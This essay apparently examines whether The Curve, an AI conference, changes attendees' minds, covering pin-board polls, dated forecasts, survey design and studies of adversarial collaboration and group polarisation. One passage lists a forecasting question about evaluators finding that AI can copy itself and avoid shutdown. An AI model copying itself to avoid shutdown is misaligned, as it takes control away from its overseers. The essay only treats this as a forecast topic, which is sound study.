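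Givens then asked whether these shared concerns could turn into "shared paths forward". They might not, since many people who wanted better internet privacy never agreed on a law. A conservative who fears government surveillance and a progressive who fears corporate surveillance may both dislike an AI assistant that reads their email, but want different people to have the power to stop it.

New acquaintances are the most believable benefit, since guests know whom they met. The volunteer left with phone contacts for many people he would never otherwise have met. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said the biggest change in his thinking was about how much the groups still had to learn from each other and how little kept them from talking. He had seen conservative think-tank staff, Hollywood actors and labour leaders working through the same problems. Hammond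 is a repeat guest who called The Curve the highlight of his year, so he was probably easier to win over than some other guests.

### What people did next

Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, made the most concrete promise of action. She wrote that her union hoped to include in its member training some of the ideas that AI company staff and others gave her in 2025. The union already had a place to use them, the National Academy for AI Instruction, which Ross describes Weingarten as leading.

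Her statement records what she intended shortly after the conference. None of the accounts cited here shows whether the training changed, and she didn't say which ideas she meant, so an outsider wouldn't know what to look for in the lessons. She also had a reason to be cautious. Pariser heard that union leaders were getting complaints from ordinary members for dealing with AI companies at all. Members might resist a training course that included suggestions from those companies, even if the suggestions were good.

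Lambert's talk that year was about open models, and he had expected China's lead in them to be a bigger topic than it was. He wrote that people still adamantly ask him whether the United States should ban open models altogether, which renewed his motivation for the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. Meeting people who are worried about AI made him want to argue with them more, and he made a smaller promise to spend more time with the communities the project affects.

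All the actions that outsiders can verify involve writing. Newton published an essay, Nicholas Carlini drafted the joint statement partly from conversations at the 2025 conference, and about a dozen guests wrote up their notes. This may only be because officials don't leave evidence the way writers do. For example, a congressional aide who reworded a bill because of something she heard at Lighthaven would probably never mention it.

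### Which way people moved

Hammond praised the conference as a "focus dial" on policymakers' binoculars that helps people from Washington see what San Francisco's technologists see. He was describing movement in one direction, towards a belief widely shared in the Bay Area and much less elsewhere, that AI will soon become far more powerful and may be very dangerous. Most of the other accounts that mention any movement describe it going the same way.

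| Guest | Edition | What they believed before | Movement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey Newton, journalist | 2024 | AI was useful and advancing, judging by his file of examples | Towards the local view, mostly for other reasons |
| Mowshowitz, blogger | 2024 | Catastrophe was likely | Further towards it, after a tabletop exercise |
| Nathan Lambert, AI researcher | 2025 | No runaway progress | None |
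| Timothy Lee, reporter | 2025 | No fast takeoff | None |
| Pariser, nonprofit co-director | 2025 | Social systems shape behaviour | Away from it, on how to make AI safe |
| Some policy staff, as the volunteer saw them | 2025 | Not recorded | Towards it, with visible alarm |

Jedidah Isler, chief science officer at the Federation of American Scientists, fits best with the policy staff, if she fits any group. She wrote after the 2025 edition that in every projection she heard there, AI advanced far faster than government works. She didn't say whether she had thought so before.

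No account cited here describes the opposite change, with an insider lengthening a timeline or lowering an estimate of risk because of a conversation at The Curve. In 2025, Kokotajlo did push back his forecast for strong AGI, but his team attributed the change to events and a better model. Helen Toner was surprised and glad to hear from the researcher at the firepit that he had grown more optimistic about his approach to building safe superintelligence. But his optimism had come from a couple of years of work with his graduate students, and she didn't say it changed her own estimate.

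Toner's talk in 2025 had a better chance of moving insiders. She argued that AI may stay "jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Among the reasons Pariser noted were that an AI's work is easier to check on some tasks than on others, and that a chatbot often can't get all the context it needs. Some work also pits the AI against an adversary, and some that looks purely mental needs a body, such as choosing a venue for an event. If she is right, a system could be superhuman at coding for years without being able to run a company. Lambert agreed, but he was already on that side. Mowshowitz agreed that jaggedness was mostly good news and might provide more time, but he doubted it would provide much.

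Newcomers could also hear insiders' claims challenged. In 2025 a senior lab official told guests that AI was writing 90 percent of the code at one leading lab. Someone else told Pariser this was "a bit of a canard", because the jobs AI had taken over were rigid and well specified and the labs were unusually good at adapting models to their own needs. Pariser reported both remarks but didn't say whether either affected his expectations.

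Visitors may move toward the local view because it is right, or at least better informed. Lab employees have seen models that nobody outside has used, and a visitor who learns something from them should change their estimate. But a steady drift in one direction should make visitors suspicious. Suppose a congressional aide thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and is sure she will come home from Berkeley saying 40 percent. She should say 40 percent now, because her estimate should already reflect what she expects to learn. If aides keep coming home with higher estimates than they predicted, either Washington is badly informed about AI or something other than evidence is persuading them, such as spending time with clever people who all fear the same thing.

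Both are plausible, and the testimony doesn't show which is right. It would help to know what a guest learned that changed her mind. A new fact about a model is a good reason to change a forecast, and she could repeat it to a colleague who didn't attend. The volunteer mentioned that policy staff had moments of alarm but didn't say what caused them.

Insiders also have more to lose by reporting a change, so some may have changed their minds after a conference without telling anyone. An outsider who becomes more worried about AI can write an essay about it, as Newton did. A safety researcher who said she had become less worried would be telling her colleagues, and perhaps her funders, that the work is less urgent. An executive who said AGI was further off would be contradicting what the company tells investors.

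## What the polls of attendees show

Guests at The Curve also answered polls by sticking pins into posters. The results give a rough idea of what dozens of people thought, including many who never wrote about the weekend. Zvi Mowshowitz published results for 2025 and 2026, but only one of the questions he reports appeared in both years. It asked how important AI will be, on a scale where 10 is close to the top. The average answer fell, although AI improved enormously between the two polls.

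### A Richter scale for technology

Nate Silver, a writer known for his election forecasts, proposed the scale in his book *On the Edge*. He modelled it on Charles Richter's 1935 scale for earthquakes. Each whole number stands for ten times the impact of the one below, and the higher numbers are much rarer.

In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Mowshowitz quotes Silver's definitions of the scale's levels. Post-it notes are a 6, credit cards a low 7 and social media a high 7. An 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, such as electricity, cars or the internet. A 9 is one of the few inventions that permanently changed human history, such as fire, agriculture or the printing press. A 10 begins a new epoch for the whole planet, and Silver's example is AI taking over humanity's dominant position.

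A 10 therefore means more than "extremely important". Someone who expects AI to do most office work within a few decades, with people still in charge, could sensibly answer 9. Mowshowitz finds that hard to imagine, because he thinks any AI good enough for a 9 would soon help people build something smarter than themselves, which would be a 10. He calls the lower ratings "backsliding", which judges the guests by his own answer. He may be right, but his argument assumes that AI can improve AI quickly and without serious obstacles, which is much of what the camps disagree about.

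People also disagree about where existing technologies belong. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s, while Mowshowitz considers it a low 6 at best. Since two well-informed writers differ by about a point on something that already exists, some of the spread on the wall probably comes from guests reading the labels differently.

### Why the average fell

In 2025 most pins were at 10, with a handful of 9s, a few above 10 and a single high 8. The person who set up the board had placed the 8 and one of the 9s as examples for guests, not as votes. In 2026 Mowshowitz counted at least five high 8s and many more 9s. By his calculation, which treated any answer above 10 as a 10, the average fell by 0.23 points.

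The real fall may have been less than 0.23. Mowshowitz used Astra, an OpenAI model, to summarise the change, and its first count included what were probably spare pins. He later added that removing them made the effect smaller, but he didn't say whether 0.23 was the corrected figure. Removing the two fake votes from the 2025 board, an 8.5 and a 9, would make the fall slightly larger, by about 0.04 if that board had 60 pins averaging 9.8.

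The drop of 0.23 is best thought of as about one attendee in four answering 9 instead of 10. Because the scale is logarithmic, the drop literally means that the typical estimate of AI's impact fell by about 40 percent, but attendees don't do that calculation when they place their pins.

The average also had little room to rise. Most people had already answered 10 in 2025, the highest value the calculation allows, so any of them who grew more alarmed over the following year would still count as a 10, while any who grew slightly less alarmed would lower the average. Mowshowitz's criticism, as he acknowledges, applies only to guests who took the question as a forecast. Someone rating what AI had done so far could reasonably have chosen 8.

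The simplest explanation is that different people came. Statisticians call this a composition effect: a group's average changes because its members changed, even if nobody's opinion did. Suppose every returning guest answered 10 again, while newcomers placed 23 percent of the pins and averaged 9. The overall average would be 0.77 × 10 + 0.23 × 9 = 9.77, a fall of 0.23.

The share of newcomers could well have been higher. Attendance grew from 220 in 2024 to about 350 in 2025, so at least 130 guests, or 37 percent, must have been new that year, even if everyone from 2024 came back. Nobody has published the figure for 2026. If it was also 37 percent, an average of about 9.4 among newcomers would be enough to explain the whole drop.

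Mowshowitz's complaint about less well-informed senior guests in 2026 fits this explanation. His Twitter followers, who presumably follow the subject more closely than most people, also gave lower ratings than the guests did. Guests from outside the usual circle would probably have lowered the average.

The same problem affects other conferences' polls. Newcomer's *CVAI London* reports an anonymous survey from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit's mid-year London event, in which 56 percent of 57 attendees thought AI was in a bubble. At the San Francisco summit in November, the figure was 80 percent. We can't tell from these percentages whether opinion in the industry soured in between or San Francisco's founders and investors were just gloomier than London's.

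### Forecasts with dates

The 2025 guests also recorded a set of forecasts by placing pins on a board. The board was hard to read, so the medians in the table are approximate. The last column relies mainly on Mowshowitz, who reviewed the forecasts just after the 2026 edition.

| Event | Median answer, October 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First one-person company worth $1 billion | 2026 | Close, but not found |
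| AI writes 90% of code | 2028 | Roughly 50% |
| AI can do 90% of remote work more cheaply than people | 2031 | Open |
| AI makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2032 | Happened in 2026, in his judgement |
| First year of economic growth above 10% | 2038, with three votes for "never" | Open |
| Most cars on American roads have no human driver | 2041 | Open |

Mowshowitz considered the discovery forecast settled days after the 2026 conference ended. OpenAI had just released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as he described them in *AI #189*, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. He thought at least one deserved a Fields Medal. In November he reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a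 computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so the question could remain open on a strict reading, but these results are surely the kind of discovery the guests had in mind.

The discovery came about six years before the median guess, but one early result is weak evidence that the guests were too cautious. Nearly every predicted event that happens within a year of a poll will be earlier than its median guess, even if the medians are excellent, because late events take longer to show up. The only forecast due by the end of 2026 is the one-person company, and the nearest example Mowshowitz found was MEDVi, which has passed a billion dollars with two people.

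Whether the forecast about code has already come true depends on what counts as code, which the poster needed to specify. Mowshowitz estimates that AI writes roughly half of all code, or probably more than 90 percent if you include code that gets thrown away. He expects the forecast to come true in 2026 or 2027, while Claude thought it was on course for 2028.

The guests' median forecasts were that AI would be able to do 90 percent of remote work more cheaply than people by about 2031, but that economic growth wouldn't exceed 10 percent until about 2038. Given that seven-year gap, even these guests seem to have believed that bottlenecks would delay AI's effect on growth, though the normal technologists would expect a longer delay.

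### Self-improvement within two years

For 2026 the organisers replaced the dated forecasts. In the new results, according to Mowshowitz, a majority of attendees expected AI to train a better successor on its own within two years, and many expected it within six months.

Eli Pariser's conversations suggest the same shift. In 2025, Pariser found a general sense that recursive self-improvement was "still some time away", possibly a few years or much longer. A year later, most of the people Pariser spoke with seemed to think it would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. Expectations at the conference probably did move closer, but we can't say by how much because none of the 2025 medians covers the same question.

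The 2026 guests expected self-improvement soon but rated AI's importance slightly lower than the 2025 guests had. Mowshowitz finds the two answers hard to reconcile. He would say the same of another 2026 board, which asked what kind of future to expect. Guests' answers varied widely and were more optimistic than he thought was justified. Many expected neither doom nor utopia, and the most common alternative was that AI would be a normal technology.

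These answers may not conflict. Someone who agrees with Arvind Narayanan that self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence could answer "within two years", "9" and "normal technology". Or the people who expected self-improvement soon may not have been the ones who answered 9. The organisers could easily have checked whether the same guests gave these answers by giving each guest a random number to write beside every pin.

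### What is wrong with pins on a wall

Guests could see earlier answers before adding their own. Mowshowitz noticed in 2025 that the forecasts clustered, perhaps because guests agreed or because people prefer not to put a pin far from everyone else's. The 2025 importance board also had an area near the bottom showing what "most Americans" think, where guests who had paid to spend a weekend with AI insiders were unlikely to put a pin.

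Nobody knows how many people answered, either. The 2025 importance board had dozens of pins, so most of the roughly 350 guests may not have answered. Those who did may well think AI is more important than those who didn't. The pins have no names, so a guest could vote twice, and no times, so Friday evening's answers can't be distinguished from Sunday afternoon's. The boards therefore can't be used to measure how the weekend affected anyone's views.

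Random error is a smaller problem. If each year had 60 independent answers with a typical spread of half a point, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.23 or more about once in 80 tries. But the answers weren't independent, and more pins of the same kind would have the same faults. Newcomer's London survey was better in that it was anonymous and Newcomer reported how many people replied.

### A survey that could answer the question

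To find out whether a conference changes minds, the organisers need to ask the same people the same questions in the week before it, in the week after it and six months later. Attendees should answer privately, under a code that links their replies without revealing their names. They should also say whether they have attended before, so the organisers can separate newcomers from regulars and remove the composition effect.

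The survey should ask for the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date. Asking "What is the chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will train a better successor with no human researchers involved?" is much more useful than asking guests to compare AI with fire or the printing press. The survey should ask about danger and policy separately. Before the conference, guests should also predict how they will answer afterwards, to show whether they could have foreseen any shift towards the prevailing view there.

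A comparison group is essential because news that comes out around the time of a conference can also change attendees' views. OpenAI's mathematics results came out within days of the 2026 edition of The Curve, and a survey of attendees the following week could not have separated the effect of those results from the effect of the conference. People who were invited but didn't attend could serve as the comparison group, since they would have read the same news. If attendees raised their estimate from 40 to 46 percent while those who stayed away went from 40 to 44, only two of the six points would be attributed to the conference.

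People who turn down an invitation may differ from those who accept. They may be busier, for example, or more likely to think the event is a waste of time. If the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which chooses the guests, has more suitable applicants than places, it could run a small randomized experiment in which it fills the last few dozen places by lottery and compares the winners with the losers.

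The survey could detect a moderate change without an enormous sample. If 150 guests answered both before and after, and the changes in their answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error (how far chance typically moves the average) would be 10/√150, or about 0.8 points. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average shift of 2.8 standard errors, or about 2.3 points.

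That calculation leaves out the comparison group, which adds its own random error. The smallest shift the survey could reliably detect rises to about 3.2 points if that group also has 150 people, and to about 4.6 if it has only 50. The survey would therefore probably miss the two-point effect in the example above. If people's answers varied by 20 points instead of 10, all these thresholds would double.

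Getting 150 pairs would require replies from about 43 percent of attendees at a conference the size of the 2025 edition, which is ambitious but possible if the organisers make the first survey part of registration. Keeping people answering for six months would be harder. Attendees who got little from the weekend are probably the most likely to ignore the last email, so the later results would tend to make the conference look more useful than it was.

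The organisers should also publish more than the average. An average rise of 2.3 points among 150 people could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 23 people moved by 15 points and the rest didn't move at all. At a mixed conference, the average could even miss the most interesting result, that the two camps moved closer together. If believers in short timelines came down from 80 to 70 percent and an equal number of skeptics went up from 20 to 30, the average would stay at 50, but the gap between the camps would shrink by a third.

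## What controlled studies of structured disagreement have found

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI spend eight weeks finding out why. It recorded their forecasts at the start and at the end. By the end, each side could explain the other's case well, but their forecasts still differed by more than a factor of 100.

A mixed conference might improve guests' opinions of their opponents, or it might change their forecasts. These outcomes need separate evidence, because people can easily come to like someone whose forecast they still think is absurd. The institute's study is the closest test so far of whether forecasts change, and it gave participants far more time than a weekend conference does.

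### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics had all taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the team expected each to put the risk above 10 percent. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

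Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The participants argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion turned combative. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

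| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that, after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, a reason that had little to do with the skeptics. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts on purpose and four lowered them.

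The study had no comparison group, so the concerned participants' worry might have fallen just as much if they had only read the news instead of taking part.

The choice of participants probably made persuasion harder, too. The skeptics had already been through a tournament designed to encourage persuasion and had still given very low forecasts. The team chose the concerned participants partly because they could present the case for worry clearly. People with less settled opinions might have changed their views more.

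The skeptics also received more instruction in their opponents' views than the other side did. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Their views still barely changed, which suggests that hearing the arguments may not be enough to persuade skeptics.

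Each group had a moderately good opinion of the other. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied. Nobody measured these opinions at the start, so we can't tell whether eight weeks of argument improved them.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics and the concerned group understood each other's views. When asked for the other side's three best arguments, both groups gave answers close to what the other side would have said. A commenter on the report noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own leading argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die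 out, so each side saw the other as predicting an unlikely series of events.

Like this study, The Curve chooses people who disagree and can be civil about it. It also lets them meet in person, which the institute suggested trying in future. But its guests don't have to summarise an opponent's view in front of a moderator or give a numerical estimate before and after. A guest who spent nearly every waking hour of the weekend arguing might reach 31 hours, the median for the study's concerned participants, but wouldn't have weeks in between to check a claim or think of a better reply.

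The institute's skeptics would also have met The Curve's requirement that guests expect AI to be transformative. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group. The study's findings therefore apply to the kind of skeptic who gets into The Curve, not to people who think AI is mostly hype.

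### Why the best crux explained so little

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain a perfect crux with two imaginary forecasters. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent, and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. But Alice puts the chance of such growth at 1 percent, and Bob puts it at 44 percent. In 2030 they will learn whether the growth happened, and then they will agree about extinction too.

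None of the real questions came close to this. One of the best was whether METR, the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The team calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

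The table gives group medians for five of the questions. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Risk if it happens / if not: concerned | Chance of event: skeptics | Risk if it happens / if not: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
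| Alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI writes AI | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |

If evaluators had made such a finding, the skeptics would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to only 1 percent. They generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. Probability theory also limits how much a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't believe there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will later put it above 1 percent, because that chance alone would make her present estimate higher than 0.1 percent.

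The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, which worried many guests at The Curve in 2026. In 2023, participants on both sides said that "AI writes AI" would make them more worried, but the concerned group's estimate would rise by about nine points and the skeptics' by about a tenth of a point, which would widen the gap. The participants were imagining something that seemed remote at the time, and they may react differently if it happens. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that self-improving AI would end the argument.

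Other popular topics for conference panels were even less useful as cruxes. The median person in either group wouldn't change their estimate at all after learning whether the government required testing of models before release, or whether the American economy grew by more than 4 percent a year.

The second and third rows suggest that people are influenced most by those they already trust. Skeptics would change their views substantially if superforecasters changed theirs, but not if alignment researchers did. The concerned group gave the most weight to alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely a sensible inference than deference, because when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. Either way, a guest who argues with the other camp starts at a disadvantage, and one respected skeptic who changes her mind could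 do more to persuade other skeptics than a panel of worried experts.

The team measured the cruxes one at a time, so several events together might close more of the gap, and there may be a better question that nobody thought of. But much of the dispute seems to concern the years after 2030. When the team asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in well-being, the median was 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. The skeptics expected everything to happen much later. Their median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

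The skeptics start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group starts from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned group also puts more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group had to argue this way, because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while skeptics can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. He wrote that if an argument fails to persuade smart people chosen for their accuracy, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. This is a good reply, but it assumes that people who are accurate about the next year or two are also accurate about the rest of the century, and the institute admits that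 nobody knows whether they are.

The two sides can still agree about policy. One skeptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high". Kokotajlo and Kapoor also agreed on recommendations in their joint statement, despite having very different forecasts.

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration report more change in beliefs than the institute found. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. One of the last group said he had learned when his own intuition held and when his collaborator's did. These are self-reports, so they may overstate the change. Scientists can also run an experiment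 on the point in dispute, which nobody can do for claims about the year 2100.

### Have the groups converged since?

The eight-week study responded to criticism of a larger one. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity over about four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* put it. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

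Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and thought a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. One participant admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought AI was hype, and he was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them. In the follow-up study, people had more time and better opponents, but the result was much the same.

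By 2025 some of the tournament's forecasts had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

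This result seems to favor the worried side, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, partly because the experts had been too optimistic about green technology. More accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. A skeptic who was wrong about AI's progress in mathematics has good reason to shorten her timelines. Whether she should also worry more about extinction depends on the link between AI's abilities and its dangers, which the tournament didn't test.

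Superforecasters do seem to have changed their minds about AI's abilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. It uses Nate Silver's scale, which guests at The Curve marked with pins, but asks about AI's impact by 2040. Experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The institute compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new panel members can't explain the change.

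On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress or a higher risk of harm than the experts do. If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters also expect AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's next survey, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the experts gave 62 percent.

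These people read the news, used the models and revised their forecasts without being paired up to argue. This suggests that watching AI improve did more to bring the groups together than months of debate had. However, the experts in these surveys include economists and policy researchers, not the worried specialists of the 2023 study, so some of the apparent convergence may come from comparing superforecasters with a less alarmed group.

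The surveys also don't settle the biggest disagreement, which is whether AI will kill everyone. The median expert sees a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it advances rapidly by 2030, and a 2 percent chance if progress is slow. The published summary gives no matching figures for superforecasters, so the two groups could now agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

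### An hour with an advocate

People who know little about AI risk seem much easier to move. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 discussing objections raised by the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave just before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or something nearly as bad, if companies develop it largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

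| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The change happened within about an hour, so news can't explain it. Social pressure might, because even though the poll was anonymous, everyone knew which answer the speaker wanted. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Both authors were also on stage. The "expert" row represents two people lowering their estimates, so it can't show that experts become less worried after such talks.

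The pattern across the other rows is more convincing. It fits the experience of Lambert and Lee, who already knew the arguments when they came to The Curve and didn't change their minds. It also helps explain why the institute's skeptics kept their views, since they had been through the arguments before.

Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that participants had genuinely updated their beliefs. But confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among those with little earlier familiarity, who had just heard a practised advocate argue one side. Kestin's objections, such as that models trained on human writing may find human values easier to understand, did little to balance a speaker who had written a book. An equally skilled skeptic might have moved the same newcomers down by 12 points. Repeating the event with Narayanan or Kapoor as the speaker would test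 this.

A talk at The Curve is more like this event than like the eight-week study. The audience has chosen to come, and many visitors from Washington know the arguments only moderately well. At The Curve they can also hear a skeptic in the next room. Kestin and Soares didn't ask attendees what they thought of people who disagreed with them, so we can't tell from their results whether such events reduce hostility.

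### When like-minded people talk

Discussion can also make people's views more extreme. Sunstein (2000), a legal scholar, drew attention to group polarisation, the tendency of members of a like-minded group to hold a more extreme version of their original view after a discussion.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this in Colorado in the summer of 2005 and reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited 63 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and formed ten groups, mostly of six people, each from a single city. The groups discussed whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. Liberals became more liberal on all three questions and conservatives more conservative,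 so the views of participants from the two cities ended up further apart.

Views within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that this happened even when people gave their opinions anonymously, so they weren't merely going along with the group in public.

One likely reason is that like-minded people know more arguments for their shared view than against it. If six people from Boulder know eight reasons to sign a climate treaty and two reasons not to, most of the new arguments each person hears will favour the treaty, and the group can become more supportive of it without anyone lying or bullying.

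A mixed conference ought to prevent this, since it brings together people who disagree, as if the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups had met jointly. The institute's eight-week study gives some support for this. None of its concerned participants became more worried after arguing with skeptics, although news from governments may be the real reason.

Mixing people helps only with the questions they disagree about. Guests at The Curve disagree about insurance, Congress and the year 2027, but nearly all of them expect AI to transform society, because the organisers ask for that. The Colorado experiment suggests that a weekend together will make them surer of this shared belief, as discussion did for like-minded groups of six from Boulder.

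Guests can also undo the mixing by choosing their own sessions and companions, as Mowshowitz thought they had in 2025. An organiser who wanted to avoid polarisation would assign some of the small groups to mix people with different views, whereas the Colorado researchers assigned theirs to put like-minded people together.

### Random samples, briefings and moderators

Deliberative polling, a method associated with the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, is designed to avoid these problems. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small moderated groups, and ask for their opinions before and after. Luskin, Sood and colleagues explain in *Deliberative Distortions?* that the aim is to bring people's views closer to those they would hold with unlimited information and time to think. They also note that critics fear discussion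 will instead make everyone think alike, push groups to extremes or let some members dominate.

Although Sunstein had reason to look for polarisation, he accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise. He attributed this to the setting, particularly the briefing materials, which give participants competing claims about facts and values. In the Colorado example, such a briefing would supply the arguments against the treaty even if nobody in the group knew them.

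Structured discussion can have large effects on opinion. Colorado Politics (2026), citing Fishkin's book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, reports that support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent among participating Republicans after one set of discussions. Many had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, but they learned that undocumented immigrants pay sales and social security taxes and have low crime rates.

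This is a striking example from a book by the method's leading advocate, and answers to the other questions may have changed much less. The change was also in policy preferences. A Republican who stopped supporting deportation wasn't making a forecast, and he may not have come to like Democrats any better.

The Curve has the small groups but lacks nearly everything else. Its guests are far from a random sample, they get no common briefing, and no one moderates their late-night conversations. A random sample would defeat the purpose of a conference for people who influence AI. But some of the small groups could easily include a few members of the public chosen by lottery, who would ask questions that insiders have stopped asking.

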